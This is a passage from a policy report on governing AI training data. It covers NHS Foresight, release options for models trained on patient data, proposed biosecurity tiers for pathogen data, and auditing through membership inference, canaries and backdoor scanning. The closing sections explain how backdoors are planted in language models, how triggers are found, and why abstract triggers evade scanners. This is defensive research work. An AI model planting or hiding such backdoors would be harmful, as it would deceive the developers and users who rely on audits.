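NIH's ban on entering data into public tools covers only its own controlled data, but researchers elsewhere can make the same mistake with other data. In early November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced that unnamed people had entered patients' information into AI tools for radiology research. They did this without the patients' permission and broke the institution's privacy policies, according to Stempniak in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*.

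The information included record numbers, dates, doctors' names, diagnoses and treatment plans, but not patients' names, addresses or financial details. Weill Cornell learned of the problem on 6 September. It suspended the research, asked for all the data involved to be deleted and is giving staff more training. It has found no evidence that unauthorised people saw the records or that anyone misused them.

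Deleting the records would solve the problem only if nobody had already trained a model on them. Staff training may help, but researchers with deadlines tend to use whatever tool is convenient, so institutions should also provide an approved tool that keeps the records inside the institution's own systems.

### How Foresight works

Foresight is the fullest test so far of how to govern a model trained on controlled data. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built it inside NHS England's secure environment. The model treats each diagnosis, admission, procedure or vaccination in a medical history as a token and learns to predict the next one, much as a language model does with text. It can then generate many possible futures for the same patient. If 30 out of 100 included a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk would be 30%.

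*Foresight* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025) describes a model with 243 million parameters, trained on eight chips in four days. Its training data covered 57 million people and about 8 billion medical events. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives the number of events as more than 10 billion, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks provided the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. A secure environment can therefore support some serious AI training, though this model was much smaller than the models behind chatbots.

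Foresight's training data had more than 30 events for every model parameter, so the model almost certainly could not store everyone's full history, though it could still have memorised some people's. At four bytes per parameter, it would take up only about a gigabyte, so anyone who got it out could have copied it easily.

King's College London reported that an earlier version had shown promise in two NHS trusts. British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* presented the national version, announced in May 2025, as a way to find high-risk patients early enough to help them. Because the data covered the whole population, the researchers also hoped to make better predictions for people with rare conditions and to expose inequalities in care. The model was restricted to Covid-19 research at the time, but they wanted to extend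 it to other uses.

### Data collected for Covid research

That restriction existed because some of the training data came from the records of general practitioners (GPs), which the NHS had begun collecting in 2020 for Covid purposes only. On 29 May 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England about Foresight. The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

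The BMA's David Wrigley said in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025) that GPs had not known about this use of the data. RCGP chair Kamila Hawthorne warned in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that losing patients' trust would undermine any benefits from AI. NHS England paused the project within days, and its data protection officer began a review.

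GPs could be unaware of the project because nobody had to ask them about it. It ran under a broad 2020 agreement between the NHS and a consortium led by Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national research institute. Merron (2025) describes the process in *NHS*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. Independent advisers reviewed the agreement eight times between June 2020 and November 2022, and a group representing GPs advised on it in June 2020 and July 2021. Each new project then needed approval from the consortium's board and from the NHS representative on it.

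Foresight began in 2023. medConfidential found no mention of it in the minutes of either advisory group.

NHS England defended the project by saying that the GPs' group had reviewed the agreement, that only approved researchers worked on the data, and that staff checked any results before release. The first point is true, but the group last reviewed the agreement before Foresight existed. The other two concern security, while the GPs objected mainly to what the data was used for.

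The researchers do address the purpose in their defence. They used Foresight to predict about 1,500 diseases as direct and indirect effects of the pandemic, both in the 30 days after a Covid infection and over all of 2023. They also kept the model and its predictions inside the environment, under the same agreement as the data.

This argument is strained, because almost any illness in 2023 could count as an indirect effect of Covid. Ellershaw and colleagues list Covid second among their aims, after showing that the NHS can train AI on national data. Their third aim is to stimulate debate about using NHS data to improve care for all patients. The model can also estimate the risk of anything in its vocabulary, so the Covid limit applied only to the questions people asked it. The GPs were probably right that the project went beyond what the data was collected for, though that does not settle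 whether it was unlawful.

Other projects under the agreement had similar problems. On 12 June NHS England's advisory group examined the eight that were still waiting to start, according to NHS England's *Meeting Minutes* (2025). The group declined to support four of them, including a study of emergency visits for dental problems, because Covid was not central enough or the purpose was too broad. It supported the other four, although medConfidential says a majority were rejected. Two members disagreed with the rest on three of the rejected projects, so even experts did not agree on what counted as a Covid purpose.

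The NHS normally lets people opt out of having their confidential records used for research, but it did not apply the national opt-out to pandemic work. If Foresight was not really pandemic research, it may have used the records of people who had a right to be left out.

### Complaints and an unfinished pause

By July 2025 the ICO was looking into a complaint from the BMA, and medConfidential sent its own. medConfidential argued that the project had skipped required reviews and that the records were still personal data even with the names removed. It also complained that the researchers had not worked out how to prove that the model contained no personal data. It accepted that the model was in a "locked folder" under NHS England's control.

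The public has learned little about what followed. NHS England (2025) updated its advisers about Foresight in a confidential session that August. In September, the regulator partly refused a request for its correspondence with NHS England (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

The main account of the result is medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which fiercely attacks HDR UK's leaders. It says the ICO concluded that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data, so the complaint no longer had a basis. The ICO also accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. The investigation report does not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell how closely the ICO examined that view.

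The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions of the model and measured its accuracy, but had not asked to export the results when the pause began. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether Foresight works. NHS England nonetheless wrote in its case study that the model "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

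According to the latest accounts, Foresight was still paused more than a year after the GPs' email. medConfidential reports that a new government direction in 2026 authorised wider use of the Covid GP data. A similar project might now win approval, even though the NHS collected the earlier records under a promise of narrower use.

The secure environment worked. No records or weights are known to have left it, and NHS England could stop all work on the model at once, which NIH could not do with Pesta's copies. The approval process failed, however. A steward should treat training a general model as a new purpose that needs its own review, even under an existing agreement, because the finished model can be used to answer questions that nobody approved.

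### Whether a model may leave

A steward has four main options once someone has trained a model on controlled data.

| Rule | What it protects | What it costs research |
|---|---|---|
| Ban release | The records and their value, if users obey | Outsiders cannot use or check the model |
| Release after memorisation tests | The records, as far as the tests can detect leaks | The time and expense of testing |
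| Host the model inside the environment | The records and their value, since the steward can watch and stop its use | Computing costs, and dependence on the platform staying open |
| License it for named purposes | The value of the data, among users who keep to the licence | A new application for every new purpose |

Releasing a model after testing is the most useful option for science, because anyone can then build on the model or look for faults in it, including backdoors. But it leaves the insurer free to use the model. Tests also find only the kinds of leak that their designers thought of, and the steward cannot recall the weights if someone later invents a better attack.

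A licence could forbid the insurer's use, but if anyone can download the weights, it would probably have as little effect as StarCoder's did. Licensing is more realistic if the steward gives the weights to a few named hospitals that it can contact and inspect. Those hospitals would still hold copies, so the steward would also need to test the model for memorised records before sharing the weights.

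medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues for hosting. Researchers can do all the safety testing inside the environment, and what leaves should be new knowledge, not the model. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which found that the drug dexamethasone helped certain groups of Covid patients. Doctors could act on that finding, and other scientists could challenge it, without seeing anyone's records.

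This works well when the aim is a discovery, but a model meant to warn individual patients cannot be reduced to one finding. A doctor would have to send it the patient's history and get a prediction back, so the steward would be running a medical service as well as a research platform. The service could also leak patient data if someone submitted the start of another person's record and asked for the rest. The steward could make this less likely by returning only risk scores, never generated histories, and by limiting how many queries each user can make.

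Hosting is still the best default for models trained on a whole country's health records, because a leak could expose millions of people and the steward can correct a mistake by closing access. Public release after testing makes more sense when leaked records would do little harm and the model has no obvious harmful use.

NIH's pause was a sensible precaution while it gathered advice, but making it permanent would have serious drawbacks. NIH could improve on it by letting teams deposit a finished model on an approved platform when their project closes. Other approved users could then check the published results without anyone having to keep a private copy.

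## Restricting data that could give a model dangerous abilities

NIH, UK Biobank and NHS England use controls to protect the people whose records they hold. Data on viruses doesn't raise the same privacy concern, so scientists often publish it for anyone to download. Some researchers now want to restrict a small part of this data, because a model trained on it could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

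They worry mainly about specialised biological models, not chatbots. These models learn from DNA or proteins much as a language model learns from text, and can then predict the effect of a genetic change or propose new sequences. In Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons?*, the law professor Doni Bloomfield describes how researchers at Stanford used such a model to design viruses that kill E. coli bacteria better than natural ones do. Those viruses don't infect people, and similar ones might treat infections that antibiotics can't. Bloomfield fears that someone will try the same with viruses that do infect people.

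Developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but biological models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. Their developers also typically let anyone download and modify them. Bloomfield argues that the models would be difficult to regulate because they are becoming cheap to build. Producing the laboratory data still takes money and expertise, so the data is easier to control.

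### Five Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use it | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
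| BDL-1 | General patterns in a broad group of viruses | Users admitted by the steward | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Some traits of viruses that threaten animals | Users with a verified identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | Some traits of viruses that threaten people | Users with an approved project | A secure environment, decoy records |
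| BDL-4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse | Users who pass advance screening | The same, plus facial recognition |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with one of the proposal's authors, puts the restricted share at about 1%. That share could still affect many scientists, because BDL-1 might include new genetic sequences from viruses that infect plants and fungi as well as animals. Someone who studies tomato diseases would then need permission to use those sequences.

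Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. This slightly overstates their support. At a 2025 conference, they endorsed the general idea of controlling the data most open to misuse. Bloomfield and colleagues designed the five levels to put that idea into practice.

Some of the proposed controls address weaknesses that the UK Biobank breach exposed. At the top two levels, the platform would build a profile of how each user types and moves the cursor, which could reveal that someone had borrowed a colleague's login. Building each profile would take months of tracking, which many researchers would find intrusive. The platform would also contain decoys, false records that few honest users would have reason to open.

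Models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay in the secure environment. The All of Us programme already keeps models trained on its data inside its platform, but the National Academies doubt that such a rule suits biological training data in general. Applying the rule only to data at the top levels would avoid most of the burden on research. The platform would need enough computing power to train AI models, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building it, with user fees helping to cover its running costs.

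### An independent board

Developers currently decide for themselves which data is too dangerous. The developers of two prominent biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out virus data. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses. Its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data includes human pathogens. Their developers consider them much safer than Evo because they analyse sequences rather than generate them. Both teams may be right, but each was assessing its own models.

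Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that no government-backed expert panel had specified which data is of concern. Pannu, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, is one of the proposal's authors. They want Congress to create a Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would be independent because the usual overseer, NIH, also pays for much of the research. A new project would go through three steps:

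1. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist works out its level, ideally with a simple tool supplied by the board.
2. A local or regional committee reviews the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself reviews the most worrying kinds of experiment.
3. A scientist who disagrees with the result can appeal to an independent body.

The deadlines and appeals respond to problems with NIH's data access committees, which can take months to decide and whose decisions are hard to challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues do not suggest how long the deadlines should be, though this would largely determine how much the system slowed research.

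The board's rules would also apply to private laboratories. NIH's main biosafety guidelines cover only institutions that accept its grants, so a company that takes no public money can ignore them. A dataset is equally dangerous whoever paid for it, so closing this gap makes sense. But that would require a law limiting what private scientists may publish, which would probably face free speech challenges. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that free expression is a reason for governments to be cautious.

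If Congress is slow to act, they want NIH to write the first version of the rules. This could only be a stopgap, because NIH would be overseeing research it funds and private laboratories would remain exempt.

The hardest part may be writing clear rules. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that existing policies are too vague because they ask scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of all four restricted levels use the same phrase. They expect the board to replace these definitions with objective ones that specify the kinds and amounts of data. Until it does, two committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

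### Models trained without virus data

The best-known evidence that withholding data works comes from ESM3, which designs proteins, and Evo 2. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the open version of ESM3 was trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, after its makers removed virus data and some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the makers' finding that leaving out virus proteins noticeably lowered the model's scores on virus-related tests.

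Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. NVIDIA, which helped develop it, says the training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi). The resulting model was poor at predicting the effects of genetic changes in human viruses. When prompted for the sequence of a human virus, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

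The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has since studied data filtering in protein models. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering was effective and weakened the targeted ability more than others. Later training can restore some of the lost ability, so the protection may not last.

These results support the five levels only indirectly, because the ESM3 and Evo 2 findings mostly concern leaving out sequences, which belong at BDL-1. The strictest controls apply to measurements of how viruses behave, on the assumption that models need these to learn the most dangerous abilities. This is plausible, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes a shortage of such measurements as a current barrier to more capable models. But neither result isolates the effect of these measurements,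 and some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will reproduce. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses and ask for experiments that add or remove one kind of data at a time. The board should see the results of such experiments before it finalizes the top levels.

### Objections to the proposal

Much of the relevant data is already public, and nobody can withdraw it. If one developer leaves it out, another can still train on it. Bloomfield and colleagues respond by proposing rules only for data that scientists have not yet produced. This is a good answer for expensive new measurements but a weak one for sequences, because new sequences often resemble ones that anyone can already download. The best evidence is therefore about sequences, the data that new rules could protect least. The board could reasonably leave most sequences open and concentrate on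 the higher levels.

Even new measurements may not stay scarce, because laboratories increasingly use AI to run automated equipment, which will make data cheaper to produce. This is a reason to set rules soon, before much more data is public, but the lower cost will also make it easier for someone to generate their own.

The National Academies pointed out in 2025 that researchers can't easily tell which training data lead a model to a particular prediction. So researchers can't pick out in advance the few items that would teach a model to make a virus more harmful, while keeping those that would help it make a virus-based vaccine safer. The main option is to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research.

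The results from ESM3 and Evo 2 only partly answer this. The models kept their other abilities, but their makers had removed whole categories of viruses, the kind of broad exclusion the National Academies had in mind. A better reply is that the proposal would not ban anyone from training on the data. A vaccine researcher could still use all of it with approval, so the drawback would be delay and inconvenience.

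Models might also learn dangerous abilities from data that nobody restricts. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) warn in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that large collections of genomes may add to a model's abilities even if the organisms are unregulated. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the levels will need revision if models can generalise well enough from ordinary sequences. No filter or access rule can determine in advance whether a model will learn dangerous abilities this way, so someone has to test the finished models too.

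Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author who admires the proposal, considers how it would have applied in early 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and vaccine makers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

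The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But the blog post points out that an expert panel would have had to recognise the outbreak's importance before anyone knew how far it would spread. An automatic exception would be faster. For example, restrictions could lapse as soon as health authorities confirmed that a new virus was spreading between people, unless the board objected within a day or two.

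But data released under any such exception stays public after the emergency. The board could instead keep the most sensitive measurements on the secure platform and approve outbreak researchers in advance, so they could start work at once. Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, suggest similar arrangements, including emergency partnerships agreed beforehand. Advance approval would suit established laboratories better than a hospital in a poor country that happened to see the first patients, so the board would have to recruit users widely.

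Scientists can avoid one country's rules by working in another, and this is the objection that Bloomfield and colleagues answer least well. They concede that their system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect countries to agree because none benefits from the spread of these abilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent. But in that project countries agreed to share data, and it is harder to get rivals to withhold data when each suspects the others of using it in secret.

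National rules could still limit what small groups without a laboratory have to work with. These groups depend on what others publish, so they would have less data if even one major research country controlled its most sensitive results. US rules would not stop a government with its own virus laboratories from producing the data itself.

### Official responses in 2026

The US has come closest to adopting the idea with a bill, the Web of Biological Data Act. NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) announced its introduction on 11 June, with support from both parties. NSCEB, a national commission on biotechnology and security, had recommended such a system. The bill would have the Department of Energy give researchers a single point of entry to biological data from many sources. The US House of Representatives' *Web of Biological Data Act*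 (2026) would require "tiered levels of cybersecurity safeguards and access controls".

Those tiers could protect privacy or commercial value as well as guard against weapons, so passing the bill would not necessarily establish the Biosecurity Data Levels. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* reports that a pilot would be due within two years and the full system within five. The American Institute of Physics's page on the bill, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action since the bill was introduced in the Senate.

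Combining controls with better data is politically sensible, because scientists may then accept the controls more readily. Judd (2026), in a memo published by the research consortium EBRC, also asks for federal infrastructure that would widen access to most data while protecting the riskiest. Judd warns that without it, the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to train AI on federal scientific data, could reproduce the current patchwork of separate systems.

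In October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the UK's resilience to biological threats. Better defences would help against any outbreak, including one caused with the help of a model trained on data that no rule covered.

Benjamin Trump and colleagues propose that developers hold back a finished model while independent experts test it and public health agencies prepare. The testing could catch abilities that came from unexpected data, but this safeguard depends on developers cooperating, whereas restricting data at its source also affects those who don't.

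Someone still has to make whatever a model designs, so Pannu also asked Congress to require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their orders and customers. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), similarly covers data governance alongside DNA screening and controls on AI models. If data controls are one barrier among several, they don't have to be perfect to be worthwhile, but there is also less reason to let them seriously hinder research.

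### Whether the levels would suit other data

The design suits data that is expensive to produce, is not yet public, is useful to relatively few people, and has dangers that experts can roughly agree on. When developers filter a web crawl, they produce labelled collections of dangerous text. These collections meet most of the conditions, so a steward could put them at one of the higher levels.

Details of unpatched software flaws are also sensitive, but for a shorter time. Security researchers often keep a flaw private until the software's maker has fixed it. A steward could lower the restriction level on such data some time after the fix, since many users are slow to update. Data about a biological virus has no date after which it becomes safe to release.

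Ordinary web text meets almost none of the conditions, and no expert could rank billions of pages by what a model might learn from them. Content that distorts a model's values fits even less well, because a government board that assigned levels to news articles would in practice decide which opinions developers could easily use.

The levels also do little against poisoning. The National Academies describe how an attacker could post a paper with slightly altered results, which developers would collect as training data. Bloomfield and colleagues call for records of who accessed or changed data only at BDL-1 and above, but most biological data would sit at BDL-0, where anyone could read it and monitoring would be optional. Data that is safe for anyone to read still needs protection from tampering, so a steward should keep signed records of changes at every level.

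## Auditing the models trained on a dataset

Harmful material can get past every check on a dataset, so auditors also have to examine the models trained on it. They may want to know whether a developer used a particular dataset, whether the data introduced a backdoor, or whether it shifted the model's values. Each question needs its own test, because evidence that a model was trained on Common Crawl, for example, doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor.

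### Testing for a single document

Membership inference tests whether a given item was in a model's training data. Models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar new text. The auditor measures how well the model predicts the item's text and counts it as training data if the score passes a threshold. One refinement compares this score with the size of the text after ordinary file compression, so that the auditor does not mistake simple, repetitive text for memorised text.

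Researchers usually summarise such a test by its AUC, which is the chance that it correctly ranks a random text from the training data against a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Reported AUCs for early tests on large language models were about 0.8, but many of these results were flawed. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as new text. Anyone can sort many of these articles by their content, since one that describes a 2023 referendum cannot date from 2016. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites a simple word-counting program that did not use the model at all. It identified 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, far better than the best real test on that benchmark.

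To avoid this problem, Wang's team used copies of models that developers had saved partway through training. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the text a model has already been trained on should not differ systematically from the remaining text. Word-counting programs could not tell the two apart, and neither could six published membership tests on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

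*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) got somewhat better results with 18 tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, but that average combines very different kinds of data. One of the top tests scored 0.78 on midtraining data, which included curated maths problems, and only 0.59 on pretraining data. Pretraining text is harder to detect because a model typically sees each document about once, and because near-copies make the distinction between seen and unseen text less clear, as *Excess Separability* (2026) explains.

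A stronger test exists, but it requires an extremely large amount of computation. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, proposed training many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it, and checking which group the audited model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to try this at scale. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. In one experiment, half of the candidate texts had been in the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently identified as training data, 713 had been in it.

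Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each test. Pretraining the largest Olmo 3 model took 47 days, so repeating it 128 times on the same machines would take more than 16 years. Auditors usually have a single deployed model and cannot train others. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) studies this situation.

Repetition makes training data easier to detect. In one of Hayes's models, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Fine-tuning data is also easier to detect. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826. On one dataset, its test found 19.8% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

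Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 documents, of which a developer used 100. A test that detects 20% of the used documents would correctly flag about 20 and wrongly flag 99, so about five in six flags would be false. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, report that tests often flag items that were not used in training but closely resemble ones that were, which a developer's lawyers could use to discredit an auditor in court.

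A more basic difficulty with public datasets is that the same page can be available from several sources. The cycling club's page is on the club's own site, in Common Crawl's archive, and perhaps in several datasets built from that archive. Even a perfect membership test would therefore show only that the model was trained on the page, not where the developer got it.

### Testing for a whole dataset

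Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents. If a test is right 55% of the time, its result for one page tells us almost nothing. But if it correctly classifies 550 of 1,000 unrelated pages, chance is an unlikely explanation, because guessing would do that well less than once in 1,000 attempts.

The auditor still needs to compare the text with similar text that was definitely not in the model's training data, such as a newspaper's unpublished drafts. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this comparison is unsound. Once a newspaper publishes an article, other sites quote and discuss it, so a model may predict the article's text better than the drafts without having trained on the article itself.

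Their broader objection also applies to membership inference. To prove that a developer used some data, the accuser must know how often a model trained without it would get the same score. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain ChatGPT without one newspaper's articles to measure this. The objection is strong in a lawsuit, where a false accusation has serious consequences. It matters less to a steward who only wants to decide which developers to contact about a poisoned file.

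A developer can also reword its data to hide the source. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, fine-tuned a model on reworded conversations between doctors and patients. A standard membership test then wrongly rated conversations written by ChatGPT as more likely to be training data than the real ones.

Huang's team instead had the model generate its own questions and answers, and compared their meaning and vocabulary with those of the original dataset. Identifying words such as "ChatDoctor" remained after the rewording. The method needs only the model's outputs, and it worked on medical and legal data. But it relies on the dataset having a distinctive style, which part of an ordinary web crawl rarely has.

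### Canaries

A steward can get much stronger evidence by preparing for an audit before releasing the dataset. A canary is a unique marker that the steward places in the data so that its use in training can be detected later. In the version that Zhang and colleagues recommend, the test goes like this:

1. The steward generates 1,000 random strings of the same length.
2. The steward picks one by lot, puts it in the dataset and keeps the other 999 private.
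3. When a developer releases a model, an auditor measures how surprising the model finds each string.
4. If the planted string is the least surprising of all, the auditor concludes that the developer used the dataset.

A model that never trained on the dataset has no reason to favour the planted string. It will find one of the 1,000 strings least surprising, and the chance that the steward happened to pick that one is 1 in 1,000. If the auditor instead accepts any position in the top k out of N strings, the false-positive rate is:

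FPR ≤ k/N

This holds for any model, and the auditor does not need to know anything about the rest of the training data. Some researchers report the result as "exposure". *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) describes exposure as highest when the canary ranks first among the N strings. Its value is then log₂(N), or about 10 for 1,000 strings.

Even with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the risk of a false accusation grows as the steward tests more models. Across 50 models that never used the dataset, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 5%. Planting two canaries, each drawn from its own list, greatly reduces this risk because the chance that both rank first by luck is one in a million for each model.

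The draw has to be random, and outsiders have to believe that it was. A steward could have an independent body conduct the draw, or publish a hash of the list and the chosen string before releasing the data. Otherwise a developer could claim that the steward chose the string after seeing which one the model preferred.

The formula limits false accusations, but the test can still miss a developer who used the data, so a negative result doesn't clear them. A filter may delete a random string as gibberish and keep the rest of the page. Repeating the string would make it easier for a model to learn, but deduplication may then remove the copies. Zhang's team gives the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article, which should look more natural to a filter.

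Canaries suit controlled data especially well because a steward could give each approved user a copy with a different canary and later work out whose copy a model had trained on. UK Biobank traced stolen records in a similar way, using each project's participant numbers.

A dataset watermark spreads a faint pattern across many items instead of relying on one string. Some watermarks leave a trace in any model trained on the data, and Zhang and colleagues accept these as sound evidence if the owner chose the pattern at random. Others can be detected only in the data. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) describes one for people who alter their work to stop developers training on it. Anyone with the secret key can tell which items the owner has altered, so a steward with permission to use the work could avoid accidentally poisoning its own dataset.

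Zhang's team also accepts long word-for-word reproduction as proof of training, which fits DFRLab's test of Llama on the RT article. But a model's failure to reproduce a text does little to show that it wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the training texts that their membership test had correctly identified, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it. A steward deciding whether to release a model trained on patients' records should run both membership and extraction tests, since a model may pass one and fail the other.

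### Searching for a backdoor

An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger could ask the model thousands of questions without noticing the backdoor. In 2020 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models from other companies and cannot inspect the training data.

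*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods for detecting backdoors. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has others to compare them with, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger.

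Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models. There are too many possible prompts to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like a planted backdoor. A steward should therefore not accuse a contributor of poisoning just because a scan finds a trigger.

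*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a way to narrow the search for triggers. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the researchers give a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue the text in 510 different ways. The model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger. A scanner then picks out recurring phrases and checks whether any of them makes the model largely ignore the rest of the prompt, become unusually predictable and depart from its normal answers. Finally, it tests the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts.

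Other teams have tried different approaches:

- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for signs of a trigger in how fine-tuning changed a model's weights.
- *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a scan of small add-on files for image generators, which tries every word or word fragment the generator recognises as a possible trigger.
- *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a language model's answers back to it as new prompts, in the hope that it will stumble on its own trigger.

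| Test | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code | None in 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights before and after fine-tuning | All 50 models in one run | 2 of 6 clean models at first, none after a correction |
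| *TokenScanner* | Weights of the add-on file | 96.55% | 10.95% |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Outputs only | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts, but none in one of the six models | 2 in 1,185 attempts on clean models |

These results are promising, but the conditions were favourable. Bullwinkel's scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would do the same about 5% of the time. Both false alarms in the weight comparison came from clean models trained at a lower learning rate than the rest. An error rate measured on models trained one way may therefore be far too low for models that other developers have trained differently.

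False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 10,000 add-on files on a sharing site had backdoors, *TokenScanner*, at its error rates, would flag nearly all of the 10, along with about 1,100 clean files. That many false alarms may be manageable, because the site could test each flagged file with the scan's top five candidate triggers, which included the real one 99.4% of the time.

The type of trigger matters even more. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the Microsoft scanner, letting a model generate text freely, on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. This wasn't a test of the full scanner, but it supports TrojAI's warning about triggers that are ideas.

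Bullwinkel's team also studied backdoors planted by fine-tuning. No one has yet shown that a model would reproduce 250 poisoned documents scattered through billions of pretraining pages as readily as it reproduces poisoned fine-tuning examples. For now, a clean scan is reasonable evidence against a crude backdoor in a fine-tuned model, but weak evidence against a careful attack through web data.

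If a scan finds a trigger, the auditor can learn much more. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly using the internal activity of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but its researchers had chosen the triggers themselves.

### Measuring a shift in values

Searching for a trigger does not help if the data has shifted a model's general preferences, as the carmaker comments did. The most direct test for such a shift, which researchers use in their own experiments, is to compare a copy of the model trained on the dataset with a copy trained without it. Any difference beyond normal variation between training runs probably comes from the dataset.

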